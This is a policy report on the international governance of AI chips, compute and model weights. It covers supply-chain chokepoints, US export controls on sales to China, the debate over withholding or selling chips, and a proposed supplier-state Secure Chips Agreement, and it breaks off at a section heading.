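# International Governance of the Supply of AI Chips, Computing Power and Model Weights

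## How AI chips and model weights are made, and who controls each step

International governance of AI supply consists of the rules, deals and threats that states use to decide who may obtain the inputs of advanced artificial intelligence. AI chips are processors built for the large parallel calculations that AI requires. Compute is the computing power these chips provide, which analysts count in arithmetic operations or in equivalents of a well-known chip. Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

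A few firms in a handful of countries control individual steps in the chip supply chain. This gives the governments of those countries, the supplier states, leverage over anyone who wants to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. The United States began to use this leverage in earnest in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and several allies later adopted their own controls. Governments and analysts disagree about what should come next. Some would keep chips from China, while others would sell them so that China remains dependent on American technology. Other proposals include a club of supplier states and a limit on AI that the United States and China would agree on and enforce through the chip supply. Many governments would prefer not to depend on anyone else. How well any of these plans could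 work depends on who controls each step and how long others would need to replace it.

### From design software to data centre

An AI chip starts as code that describes what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation software turns that code into a layout of tens of billions of transistors and tests it before manufacturing. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, sell most of this software. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026), in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, call them a near-duopoly and, based on analysts' assessments, estimate that China is five to ten years from producing its own design software.

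The design usually comes from Nvidia, a Californian firm that owns no factory. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent. That may overstate its share of the world's computing power, because Google also designs chips and was their only direct customer until 2026, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI. Amazon and AMD design chips too. A buyer in a dispute with Nvidia can therefore turn to another supplier at once, but one in a dispute with the US government has far less choice, because most of the alternatives are also American. The main exception is China's Huawei, whose output depends as much on Chinese factories as on its own designers.

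A factory uses light to project a chip's design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser from the German firm Trumpf hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning the tin into a plasma that emits EUV light. Mirrors from Zeiss, also German, direct the light to the wafer. ASML, a Dutch firm, assembles the machines and has a near-monopoly on them. Natalucci and Rebucci estimate that China would need five to ten years to build an equivalent.

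Japan's position is harder to quantify. Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO supply silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron builds machines that coat and etch them. Natalucci and Rebucci call Japan dominant in both materials and wafer equipment, but their estimate of five to ten years covers only design software and EUV machines. Belfield (2024) gives a looser judgement for the whole supply chain in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writing that on most assessments a Chinese chain independent of foreigners was "years if not decades away".

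Fabrication, the making of the chip itself, takes months and many hundreds of steps. Taiwan's TSMC does most of it. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC had 75 percent of the contract chipmaking market, Samsung 6 percent and China's SMIC 5 percent, according to the market tracker Counterpoint Research (2026). These figures include older and simpler chips for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's position in AI chips. TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity at the 3-nanometre generation and beyond, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

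TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung still needs to raise its yield, the proportion of working chips on each wafer, before it can win many advanced orders, and Counterpoint Research found that its share slipped again in the third quarter. A TSMC customer could perhaps move some production to Intel and Samsung over a few years. But Intel is American and Samsung is South Korean, so this would do little for a state that the United States and its allies had jointly cut off.

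An AI processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM) places stacks of memory chips right beside it. Three firms supply virtually all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). But in the market for DRAM, the broader family of memory that includes HBM, China's CXMT held 9 percent in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

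CXMT might not need long to replace the Korean memory makers in volume. A second factory in Beijing should bring it to around 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). It is much less clear whether CXMT can make HBM in quantity. The analysts Herald Business interviewed treat CXMT's HBM capacity as something its stock market listing might pay for, and in November Counterpoint Research expected CXMT's overall share to shrink once the Korean firms began delivering the next generation, HBM4.

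Even friendly buyers cannot get enough HBM. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and in *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, Epoch AI says it expects the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the four biggest American designers' spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while processor dies stayed at 13 or 14 percent.

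Packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks on a common base. AI chips usually use a method called CoWoS. Epoch AI identifies TSMC as the company that performs it, so the Taiwanese firm handles a second step in the supply chain. China is one of the world's largest centres for ordinary assembly and testing, but that work is technically easier.

Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. AI firms can get more wafers by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but they have almost no one to outbid for HBM and CoWoS. Restricting those two inputs would therefore affect little besides AI, whereas restricting advanced wafers would hit the phone industry first.

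Finished chips go into data centres, where American ownership is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It counts different chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chips' specifications, and their actual performance can differ a good deal.

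Data centres are physically the easiest step to replace, because a rich state can build one within a few years if someone will sell it the chips. A cloud company's commercial position is harder to replace. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a company with its own cloud platform can reserve scarce processors for itself, give computing credits to developers and compete with those same developers. Control of computing power therefore gives leverage over AI companies as well as states.

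Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each "dual-use" good (one that serves both civilian and weapons programmes) has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments, oversees exports of these goods. Belfield infers that chips should be easier to monitor than fissile material, and that an agreement would need only a few participants: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Germany, home to Zeiss and Trumpf, arguably belongs on the list. He also estimates, with earlier co-authors, that the AI chips to be controlled are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made, so strict controls could leave ordinary electronics unaffected.

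The comparison with uranium is useful for counting firms but less so for judging how long control will last, because the number of manufacturers can change quickly. CXMT's rise in DRAM, for example, took only a few years. Unlike uranium, chips go out of date within a few years, which favours the supplier because buyers cannot build a lasting stockpile and must keep buying.

### From compute to weights

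A model begins as a very long list of numbers set more or less at random. During training, the computer takes a stretch of text, has the model predict what comes next, measures the error, and works out for every number whether a small increase or decrease would have reduced that error. It then adjusts them all slightly and repeats the procedure on the next stretch, over trillions of words and word fragments. The numbers at the end are the weights. A common rule of thumb for the cost is

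*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of word fragments in the training text. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

According to the figures Belfield uses, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. An H100 in a large cluster can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a training run of GPT-4's size would take ten thousand of them about 58 days and a single one nearly 1,600 years. The case for governing AI through chips rests on this need for so many of them. Better algorithms could reduce that need by getting more ability from the same number of operations. Belfield says his proposals would lose much of their point if algorithms improved enough, or if developers could spread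 training over many scattered sites.

AI chips are used both to train models and to run them. OpenAI's computing power grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Roughly half of the 2025 total went to research and training, and the other half went to inference, or running finished models, for OpenAI's users, who numbered around a billion.

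Model weights are much easier to move and copy than the chips used to produce them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a fast office connection of ten gigabits a second can send it abroad in under 15 minutes. Unlike a firm that sells a chip, a firm that hands over weights still has them. The customer can make a thousand more copies for almost nothing, and the seller cannot recall them. When weights are sent online, customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

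Because model weights are easy to copy, many developers never sell the weights of their best models. They keep the file in their own data centres and sell access to the model over the network. They can cut off this access at any time. Developers who publish open-weight models, which anyone may download, permanently give up that control. Weights can also be stolen, and a thief can copy them as easily as the developer can.

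Using a model requires both its weights and chips to run them on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 13 of them to hold a trillion-weight model, and many thousands to serve millions of people. A state that controls chips may therefore be able to limit how many copies of a model run at once, even though it cannot easily stop another state from possessing the weights.

### Watching, cutting off and the law that makes it possible

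Economic strength is now usually understood as the power that comes from a central place in an economic network. Ten years ago, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence*, Washington thought that its strength lay in writing the rules of trade and finance. The newer view owes most to *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), which argues that global networks tend to develop a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and governments then find that they can use them as a source of power.

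A state with authority over a network hub can use it against rivals in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through the hub and so learn what its rivals are doing (the "panopticon effect"), or it can deny them use of the hub (the "chokepoint effect"). SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has been used for both purposes. American officials searched its records for terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

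Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that can give orders to its operators. The United States could compel its internet companies to hand over data, but it had no comparable institutions for making them cut other countries off. Where several states share the hubs, they may have to act together.

AI chips fit this account fairly well. A cloud company knows which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and a government with authority over that company could ask for their names. Cutting off access is harder because the hubs are in different countries. The US government has direct authority over Nvidia and Synopsys, but ASML is subject to Dutch law and TSMC to Taiwanese law.

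The United States controls chip exports through licences, which are government permissions to send listed items abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps one list of controlled goods, software and technology, and another of foreign companies that face special restrictions. An exporter checks whether the combination of product, destination, buyer and intended use requires a licence. If it does, the exporter applies, and officials grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The foreign direct product rule extends this system to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC may need an American licence to deliver it because TSMC uses American tools, even though the chip never enters the United States. Natalucci and Rebucci describe the rule as covering any foreign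 good produced in this way, but it applies only to specified technologies and to particular destinations or buyers. They correctly explain that the rule works because every modern chip depends at some stage on American design software or manufacturing tools, and a foreign firm that defied the rule could lose access to them.

### Which of these steps are chokepoints

Many goods come mainly from one country but give it little or no power over others. Fishman, who has written a history of American economic warfare, sets three conditions for a true chokepoint. First, one country or close coalition must have a near monopoly, typically around 90 percent of the market. Second, the target must have no substitute in the short term. Third, cutting off supply must hurt the target much more than it hurts the state that imposes the cutoff.

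Three of his cases fail to meet all the conditions. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13 percent of global imports, so a country that loses the American market can still sell to nearly all the rest. In early 2020 China supplied about three-quarters of American medical masks and curbed exports, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect them, but heavy tariffs on Canada would raise American fuel and electricity prices and disrupt car plants, and Washington eventually exempted most of the trade. Refined rare earths, of which China produces about 90 percent, meet all three conditions.

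The table applies the same conditions to four goods in the AI supply chain. The verdicts are an interpretation of the evidence above, and Fishman himself discusses only AI chips.

| Good | Near monopoly? | No short-term substitute? | More harm to the target than to oneself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Yes: ASML, with German lasers and optics | Yes: five to ten years for China, on Natalucci and Rebucci's figure | Probably: ASML loses sales, while the target loses the standard route to the finest chips |
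| AI chips | Yes: Nvidia has over 85 percent, and most of its rivals are American | Largely: Huawei is the main source outside American control | Disputed: sales to China help to pay for American design work |
| Memory | Yes for HBM, with three firms in two countries; less so for DRAM in general | Yes for HBM at present; CXMT already sells other DRAM | Yes while HBM is scarce; less clear in a glut |
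| Model weights | No: developers in several countries, China among them | No: open-weight models are free to download | Doubtful: a refusal costs revenue and the target can turn to another model |

Lithography is the strongest point of control. For AI chips, the main doubt is how much restrictions would harm the supplier. China accounts for a third to a half of world demand for semiconductors of all kinds, and Natalucci and Rebucci stress that American designers need that revenue to keep investing. Their argument is fair over a decade but matters less in the present shortage, because Nvidia can probably sell in the United States any chips it is barred from selling in China. The same is true of HBM, and in both cases restrictions would cost the supplier more if supply caught up with demand.

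The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shows why Fishman's word "coalition" matters. South Korean firms hold most of the market, but if Seoul alone refused a customer, Micron, an American firm with 18 percent, could in principle step in. The Korean firms could likewise step in if Washington acted alone. The two governments have a near monopoly only when they act together, or when Washington applies its own rules to the Korean firms because they use American tools.

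Model weights don't meet the first two conditions. Marciniak notes that the gap between the leading closed and open-weight models had narrowed substantially on several benchmarks in 2024, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot have continued to compete with the leading closed models since. The US government could order a company to keep its best weights in the country, which would deny others a real advantage for the months before a rival matched the model. But the order would give the government no leverage over a state that was content with the second-best model and had the chips to run it.

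## The American argument over withholding chips or selling them

Since 2022 Americans have argued over whether Fishman's third condition holds for AI chips, that is, whether cutting China off does more harm to China than to the United States. Many members of Congress from both parties want to withhold the chips, as do Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and policy institutes such as the Institute for Progress in Washington. Nvidia wants to sell them, within limits, and President Trump has mostly agreed, although some of his officials do not. Policy has swung between the two positions, in one case within three months.

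### Controls from October 2022 to January 2026

The controls of October 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that crossed two thresholds at once. One was for the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. The other was for total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, write as

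TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*,

where *M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. Multiplying by *b* prevents a chip from scoring higher merely by using shorter numbers. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion of these steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold was 4,800.

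Nvidia responded with the H800, which had practically the same processor as the H100 but slower links to other chips. That kept it under the first threshold, so Nvidia could sell it in China until a stricter rule covered it in October 2023. From then on, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its links were, and so did a chip with a lower TPP if its silicon area was small enough. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, which meant a large cut in processing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, has 23.6 times the TPP of an H20.

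In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could obtain chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries faced a ceiling of about 50,000 H100s each over three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators.
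- China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal.

The rule would also have restricted exports of some model weights. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore were all in the middle tier. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, they resented the idea of having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier.

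After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the long uncertainty that followed. Officials formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, in the same measure that required new licences for data centres serving Chinese companies.

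The administration preferred promoting sales to friendly countries over rationing them. Its American AI Exports Program, managed by the Commerce Department, offers foreign customers "full-stack" packages of American chips, models and software. A country that has built its AI on such a package should have less reason to turn to Huawei. Foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia that sell the packages, and the Atlantic Council thinks this makes the programme less attractive to partners. In February 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios announced a separate initiative to bring in companies from partner countries, but the Commerce Department's March guidance did not mention it.

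The American argument over chip sales is almost entirely about China, and people who oppose selling chips there can still support this programme. It grew out of Trump's AI Action Plan. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to keep AI chips from China, but MeriTalk reported that he planned to write nearly all of that plan into law.

The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The government took 15 percent of the revenue, according to UA.News' *US Democrats investigate Nvidia H200 chip sales to China*. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its similar MI325X, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. An H200 has about 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, so this was a much bigger concession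 than allowing H20 sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials now judge applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

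The easier treatment applies only to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal. The government collects the 25 percent separately from this rule, as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Two senior Democrats, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, have objected that the tariff law is meant for dangerous imports and gives no authority over exports.

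Congress reacted quickly. Roll Call (2026) reported that Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 on 21 January for his bill, which would require licences for certain chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and, according to ArcaMax, endorsed a post complaining that it would handicap Trump in dealing with China.

### The case for withholding

In a speech to The Ripon Society (2026), a Republican group, Mast said that Congress normally has no business telling chip companies where to sell, but he makes an exception for AI chips because he considers them essential to American military dominance. At a hearing in January, he said that China would likely overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the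 lead, but they warned that more American chips could greatly speed up its AI and military programmes.

The argument for withholding chips depends on how many China can get, because a country short of chips must choose between training bigger models and serving more users. Its supporters believe Chinese factories cannot make up the shortfall soon. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. When domestic production is that small, even a modest number of imported chips adds substantially to China's supply. The argument is weaker for military uses that need only a few thousand chips, since China can spare that many under almost any controls.

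Refusing to sell chips achieves little if the customer can make them, so supporters of withholding chips also want tight controls on chipmaking equipment. Mast said in April 2026 that China could not make its own advanced chips without foreign tools and probably would not be able to for years, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, told senators in June that equipment controls were crucial to the American lead. An administration official can therefore favour selling H200s to China while wanting to deny it the machines to make an equivalent.

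In December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that profit would never come before patriotism. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits for years at the expense of national security. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces both speeches.

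Mast has a more economic answer. He wants American and allied companies to get the best chips first, without bidding against Chinese buyers who want millions of them. This argument has some force even for an older chip like the H200, because H200s made for China use scarce high-bandwidth memory that could go into other chips.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that not selling chips to China was the right strategy because sales would boost Chinese industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Amodei also argues that if authoritarian states are short of chips for a few years, democracies will have time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead.

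That works only if the leading companies use their lead to take more care. Mast and Scott both talk about a race that America has to win, but a developer that uses its whole lead to go faster gains no safety from it. Warren is closer to Amodei here, since she told the same hearing that the country needs to rein in unlimited AI development.

### The case for selling

Huang gave the fullest recent version of the opposite case in remarks to House members on 1 December 2026. The Business Times printed them in full in *‘I take full responsibility’*. He argued that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. If American chips are the global standard, he said, Washington has more power to decide who gets the most advanced ones.

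Software is a large part of this dependence. Programmers write AI code for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, its programming platform, and a company that moves to Huawei has to adapt and retest that code and retrain its engineers. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that CUDA and its libraries are still ahead of AMD's and Intel's equivalents, and attribute much of Nvidia's success to this software. A Chinese company that keeps buying Nvidia chips has less reason to switch. Counting this dependence as leverage for Washington is difficult, however, because the government could use it only by threatening to cut off sales, which Huang says drives customers to Huawei.

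Huang's argument about Huawei has done the most to persuade the White House. He told the House members that restrictions can give the company "a protected home market" in which to build scale and develop rival standards, and that it could then sell abroad and spread Chinese influence. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead. The comparison is loose, because there was no large American maker of 5G radio equipment for Washington to hold back. It is a better argument for having an American product to sell around the world than for selling that product to China.

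The third argument for selling is money. Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion. Trump said H200 sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Revenue from China can pay for the next generation of chips, as Natalucci and Rebucci stress.

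At present, Nvidia has little need of sales to China. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts licensed sales there at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December that demand still exceeded supply and that stricter controls would not change the company's forecast of 75 percent revenue growth, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*.

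Huang accepts that national security must limit chip sales and that America should get the newest chips first, and more of them than any other country. In an interview recorded in autumn 2026, he called the restrictions a mistake and said that anyone who cares about AI safety must open dialogues with China, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*. But the two governments could hold such talks without any chip sales.

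Nvidia has become more cautious since Congress began asking about possible smuggling through one of its large customers. On 30 November it said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. In his written Senate testimony of 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) repeated the principle that the world should build on American technology. He left out the passages on Huawei and 5G that he had used with the House two days earlier, though this may be a change in emphasis rather than in his views.

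### A sale of 100,000 H200s

If Nvidia got a licence to sell 100,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, the sale would come to 100,000 H100-equivalents, measured by processing performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300 has 3.54 times the processing performance of both the H200 and the H800. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so one H200 counts as one H100. The sale would provide about as much processing performance as 28,000 B300s.

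At the sustained speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second used earlier for the H100, the chips together could repeat a training run as large as GPT-4's in about six days. Their combined computing power is about 6 percent of OpenAI's in 2025, and twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years.

The conversion understates the H200's value for running models because it ignores memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, while an H100 has 80. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs at least 13 H100s but only 8 H200s. The 100,000 H200s could therefore hold 12,500 copies of the model, compared with about 7,700 for the same number of H100s.

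At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the buyer pays $3 billion, which is less than 3 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter of late 2026. A 25 percent levy on the full price would bring the US government $750 million. Under the 50 percent limit, Nvidia must also have shipped at least 200,000 H200s to American users. The table applies each side's general arguments to the sale.

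| Effect of the sale | For those who would withhold | For those who would sell |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company gains 100,000 H100-equivalents | The main loss: larger training runs, more copies of models in use, and possible military use | An acceptable cost: the chip is two generations old and Americans have more and better ones |
| Chinese engineers go on using CUDA | Little gain, since Beijing will replace American chips as soon as it can | The main gain: moving to Huawei stays expensive |
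| Huawei may lose orders | Little gain, since Huawei's output is limited by its factories and not by its orders | A gain: Huawei has less money and fewer users to help it improve |
| Nvidia receives $3 billion and the government up to $750 million | A small gain that does not justify the risk | A gain: money for research, jobs and taxpayers |
| Scarce memory and packaging go into chips for China | A loss: American and allied buyers wait longer | No loss if the exporter's certificate is accurate |

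The example is close in size to real licences, many of which were for 75,000 chips. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved about 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested for China, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all, China would have gained about half as much computing power as OpenAI had in 2025, counting each chip as one H100. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

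The approvals included 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon now lists as linked to the Chinese military. Only Tencent was on the list when officials approved the licences, according to Business Today. Its approval shows that case-by-case review did not automatically exclude listed companies.

### What each side expects to happen

Amodei's case for withholding chips and Huang's case for selling them can both be right, over different periods. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution, and Del Sozzo and colleagues say the policy wholly failed to stop the machines from spreading to America and continental Europe. But Amodei needs only a delay of a few years, while Huang is worried about who supplies the world after that. Evidence from 2026 bears more directly on whether controls can achieve that delay than on who supplies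 the world afterwards. The cases differ on five points.

- **China's models.** If withholding works, Chinese developers should run short of compute while controls are tight, and their best models should fall further behind or reach fewer users. If the case for selling is right, better algorithms and domestic chips should make up most of the shortage.
- **Huawei.** Huang's argument implies that Huawei will grow faster the less Nvidia can sell in China, and will then win customers abroad. Mast's implies that a lack of foreign tools will hold back Huawei's output whether Nvidia sells or not.
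- **Chinese demand.** If sales create dependence, Chinese companies should buy large numbers of H200s when they can and put off moving away from CUDA. If they do not, Beijing should limit imports and keep pushing domestic chips even when Washington is willing to sell. Sacks himself said in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, that China was rejecting the H200, a remark that Roy (2026) recalled in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.
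- **Nvidia's next generation.** If Chinese revenue matters to American innovation, losing it should lead to smaller research budgets or later chips. If it does not, Nvidia should sell the same scarce capacity to other customers and keep to its schedule.
- **Safety.** Amodei's argument implies that American developers with a comfortable lead will take longer over testing and release. If they go just as fast with a large lead as with a small one, withholding chips may still help the United States against China, but it does not buy time for safety.

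## The case for a club of supplier states

Amodei's safety argument relies on the leading companies to use their lead well, but nothing obliges them to. Some supporters of chip controls would create that obligation by requiring any developer or state that wants large numbers of chips to accept safety rules first. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed such a scheme in 2024, to be applied to companies within a country and then to whole countries.

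### Chips as a condition for developers

Only a few companies have enough chips to train a frontier model. In 2024 the usual threshold for extra scrutiny was a training run of 10²⁶ operations, five times the size of GPT-4's. Belfield describes four things that a government could require above it:

- The company gives notice before the run begins. In time it would also have to submit a risk assessment, and a regulator could refuse permission, as regulators already can for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.
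- It reports how it protects the weights from theft. RAND, an American research institute, ranks security from level 1 to level 5. According to Belfield, no company had yet reached level 3, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.
- Owners of large data centres report them, along with big jobs that they run for foreign customers. Later on, auditors would receive anonymised records of how much the chips are working.
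- The company shares the results of its safety tests. Independent testers would eventually run their own, and a regulator could hold back the release.

If a company refused, the government would bar it from accumulating the chips for such a training run. This would take effect before the dangerous model exists, unlike a fine, which comes after.

American law gives Washington much less power of this kind over its own developers than over foreign ones. Export licences cover goods that leave the country, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law before officials could stop an American company from filling a data centre in Texas with chips. An executive order by President Biden required developers to report large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Denying a developer new chips would also take time to have an effect. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, enough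 in principle to repeat GPT-4's training run in about eight hours. Losing access to new chips would put it at a disadvantage only as its rivals installed better ones.

Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less effective over time, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold. If a new model matched the best earlier scores on a broad set of tests with less compute, the panel could lower the threshold. But each reduction brings more companies under the rules, and the smallest forbidden run becomes easier to hide because it needs fewer chips.

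### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

A country with strict rules may lose developers to one without them. Belfield calls the second country a compute haven, by analogy with a tax haven, and asks why supplier states would sell it chips that it could use to undercut them. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, which he builds up to in four phases, supplier states would refuse to supply large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with internationally agreed safeguards.

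Supplier states begin by giving every advanced chip an identity number and recording each transfer in a registry, from factory to data centre to scrapyard. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start with. That list already looks short because it omits Oracle, now one of the largest owners of AI chips, though Nvidia's reports would at least show what it had sold to Oracle.

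The second phase adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any moment. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is held accountable, so every seller has a reason to check its buyers. Auditors also visit factories, dealers and data centres at random, and would need to check only a sample of chips. If 5 percent of a company's chips are missing, an auditor who asks to see 60 chips picked at random from the registry has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

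In the third phase, manufacturers build controls into the chips. A chip might confirm roughly where it is, or stop working unless it regularly receives a fresh digital licence. Belfield also describes chips that start a large training run only after several parties have approved it. For states that cannot have the normal chips, he suggests selling versions with slow links, which are harder to join into a large cluster. Nvidia's H800 counts against that idea, because the United States stopped treating slow links as enough after a year.

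Only the fourth phase makes a state's access to chips depend on safety. An International AI Agency, which does not yet exist, would write common safeguards, check that states follow them and help members to benefit from AI. Supplier states would sell chips only to states that complied. A refused state could try again once it had changed its rules, and it could not rely for long on the chips it already had.

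Belfield points out that the earlier phases also help against smuggling, so governments can carry them out now and decide about the safety condition later. This makes the scheme easier to start, but it also means the supplier states could complete three phases, and control chips far more tightly than today, without ever adding the safety condition.

Other members would find it very hard to hold the United States to such an agreement. Nvidia is American, so any refusal to supply the United States would have to come from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Belfield considers a similar threat when he discusses a joint AI project among allies, who might withhold their chipmaking and talent from an American project that shut them out. He doubts that East Asian governments could carry out the threat, because they rely on the United States for defence against China. The same doubt applies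 to safety rules. An American government that did not want to regulate its own developers could probably ignore the agreement while enforcing it on others.

### The nuclear bargain

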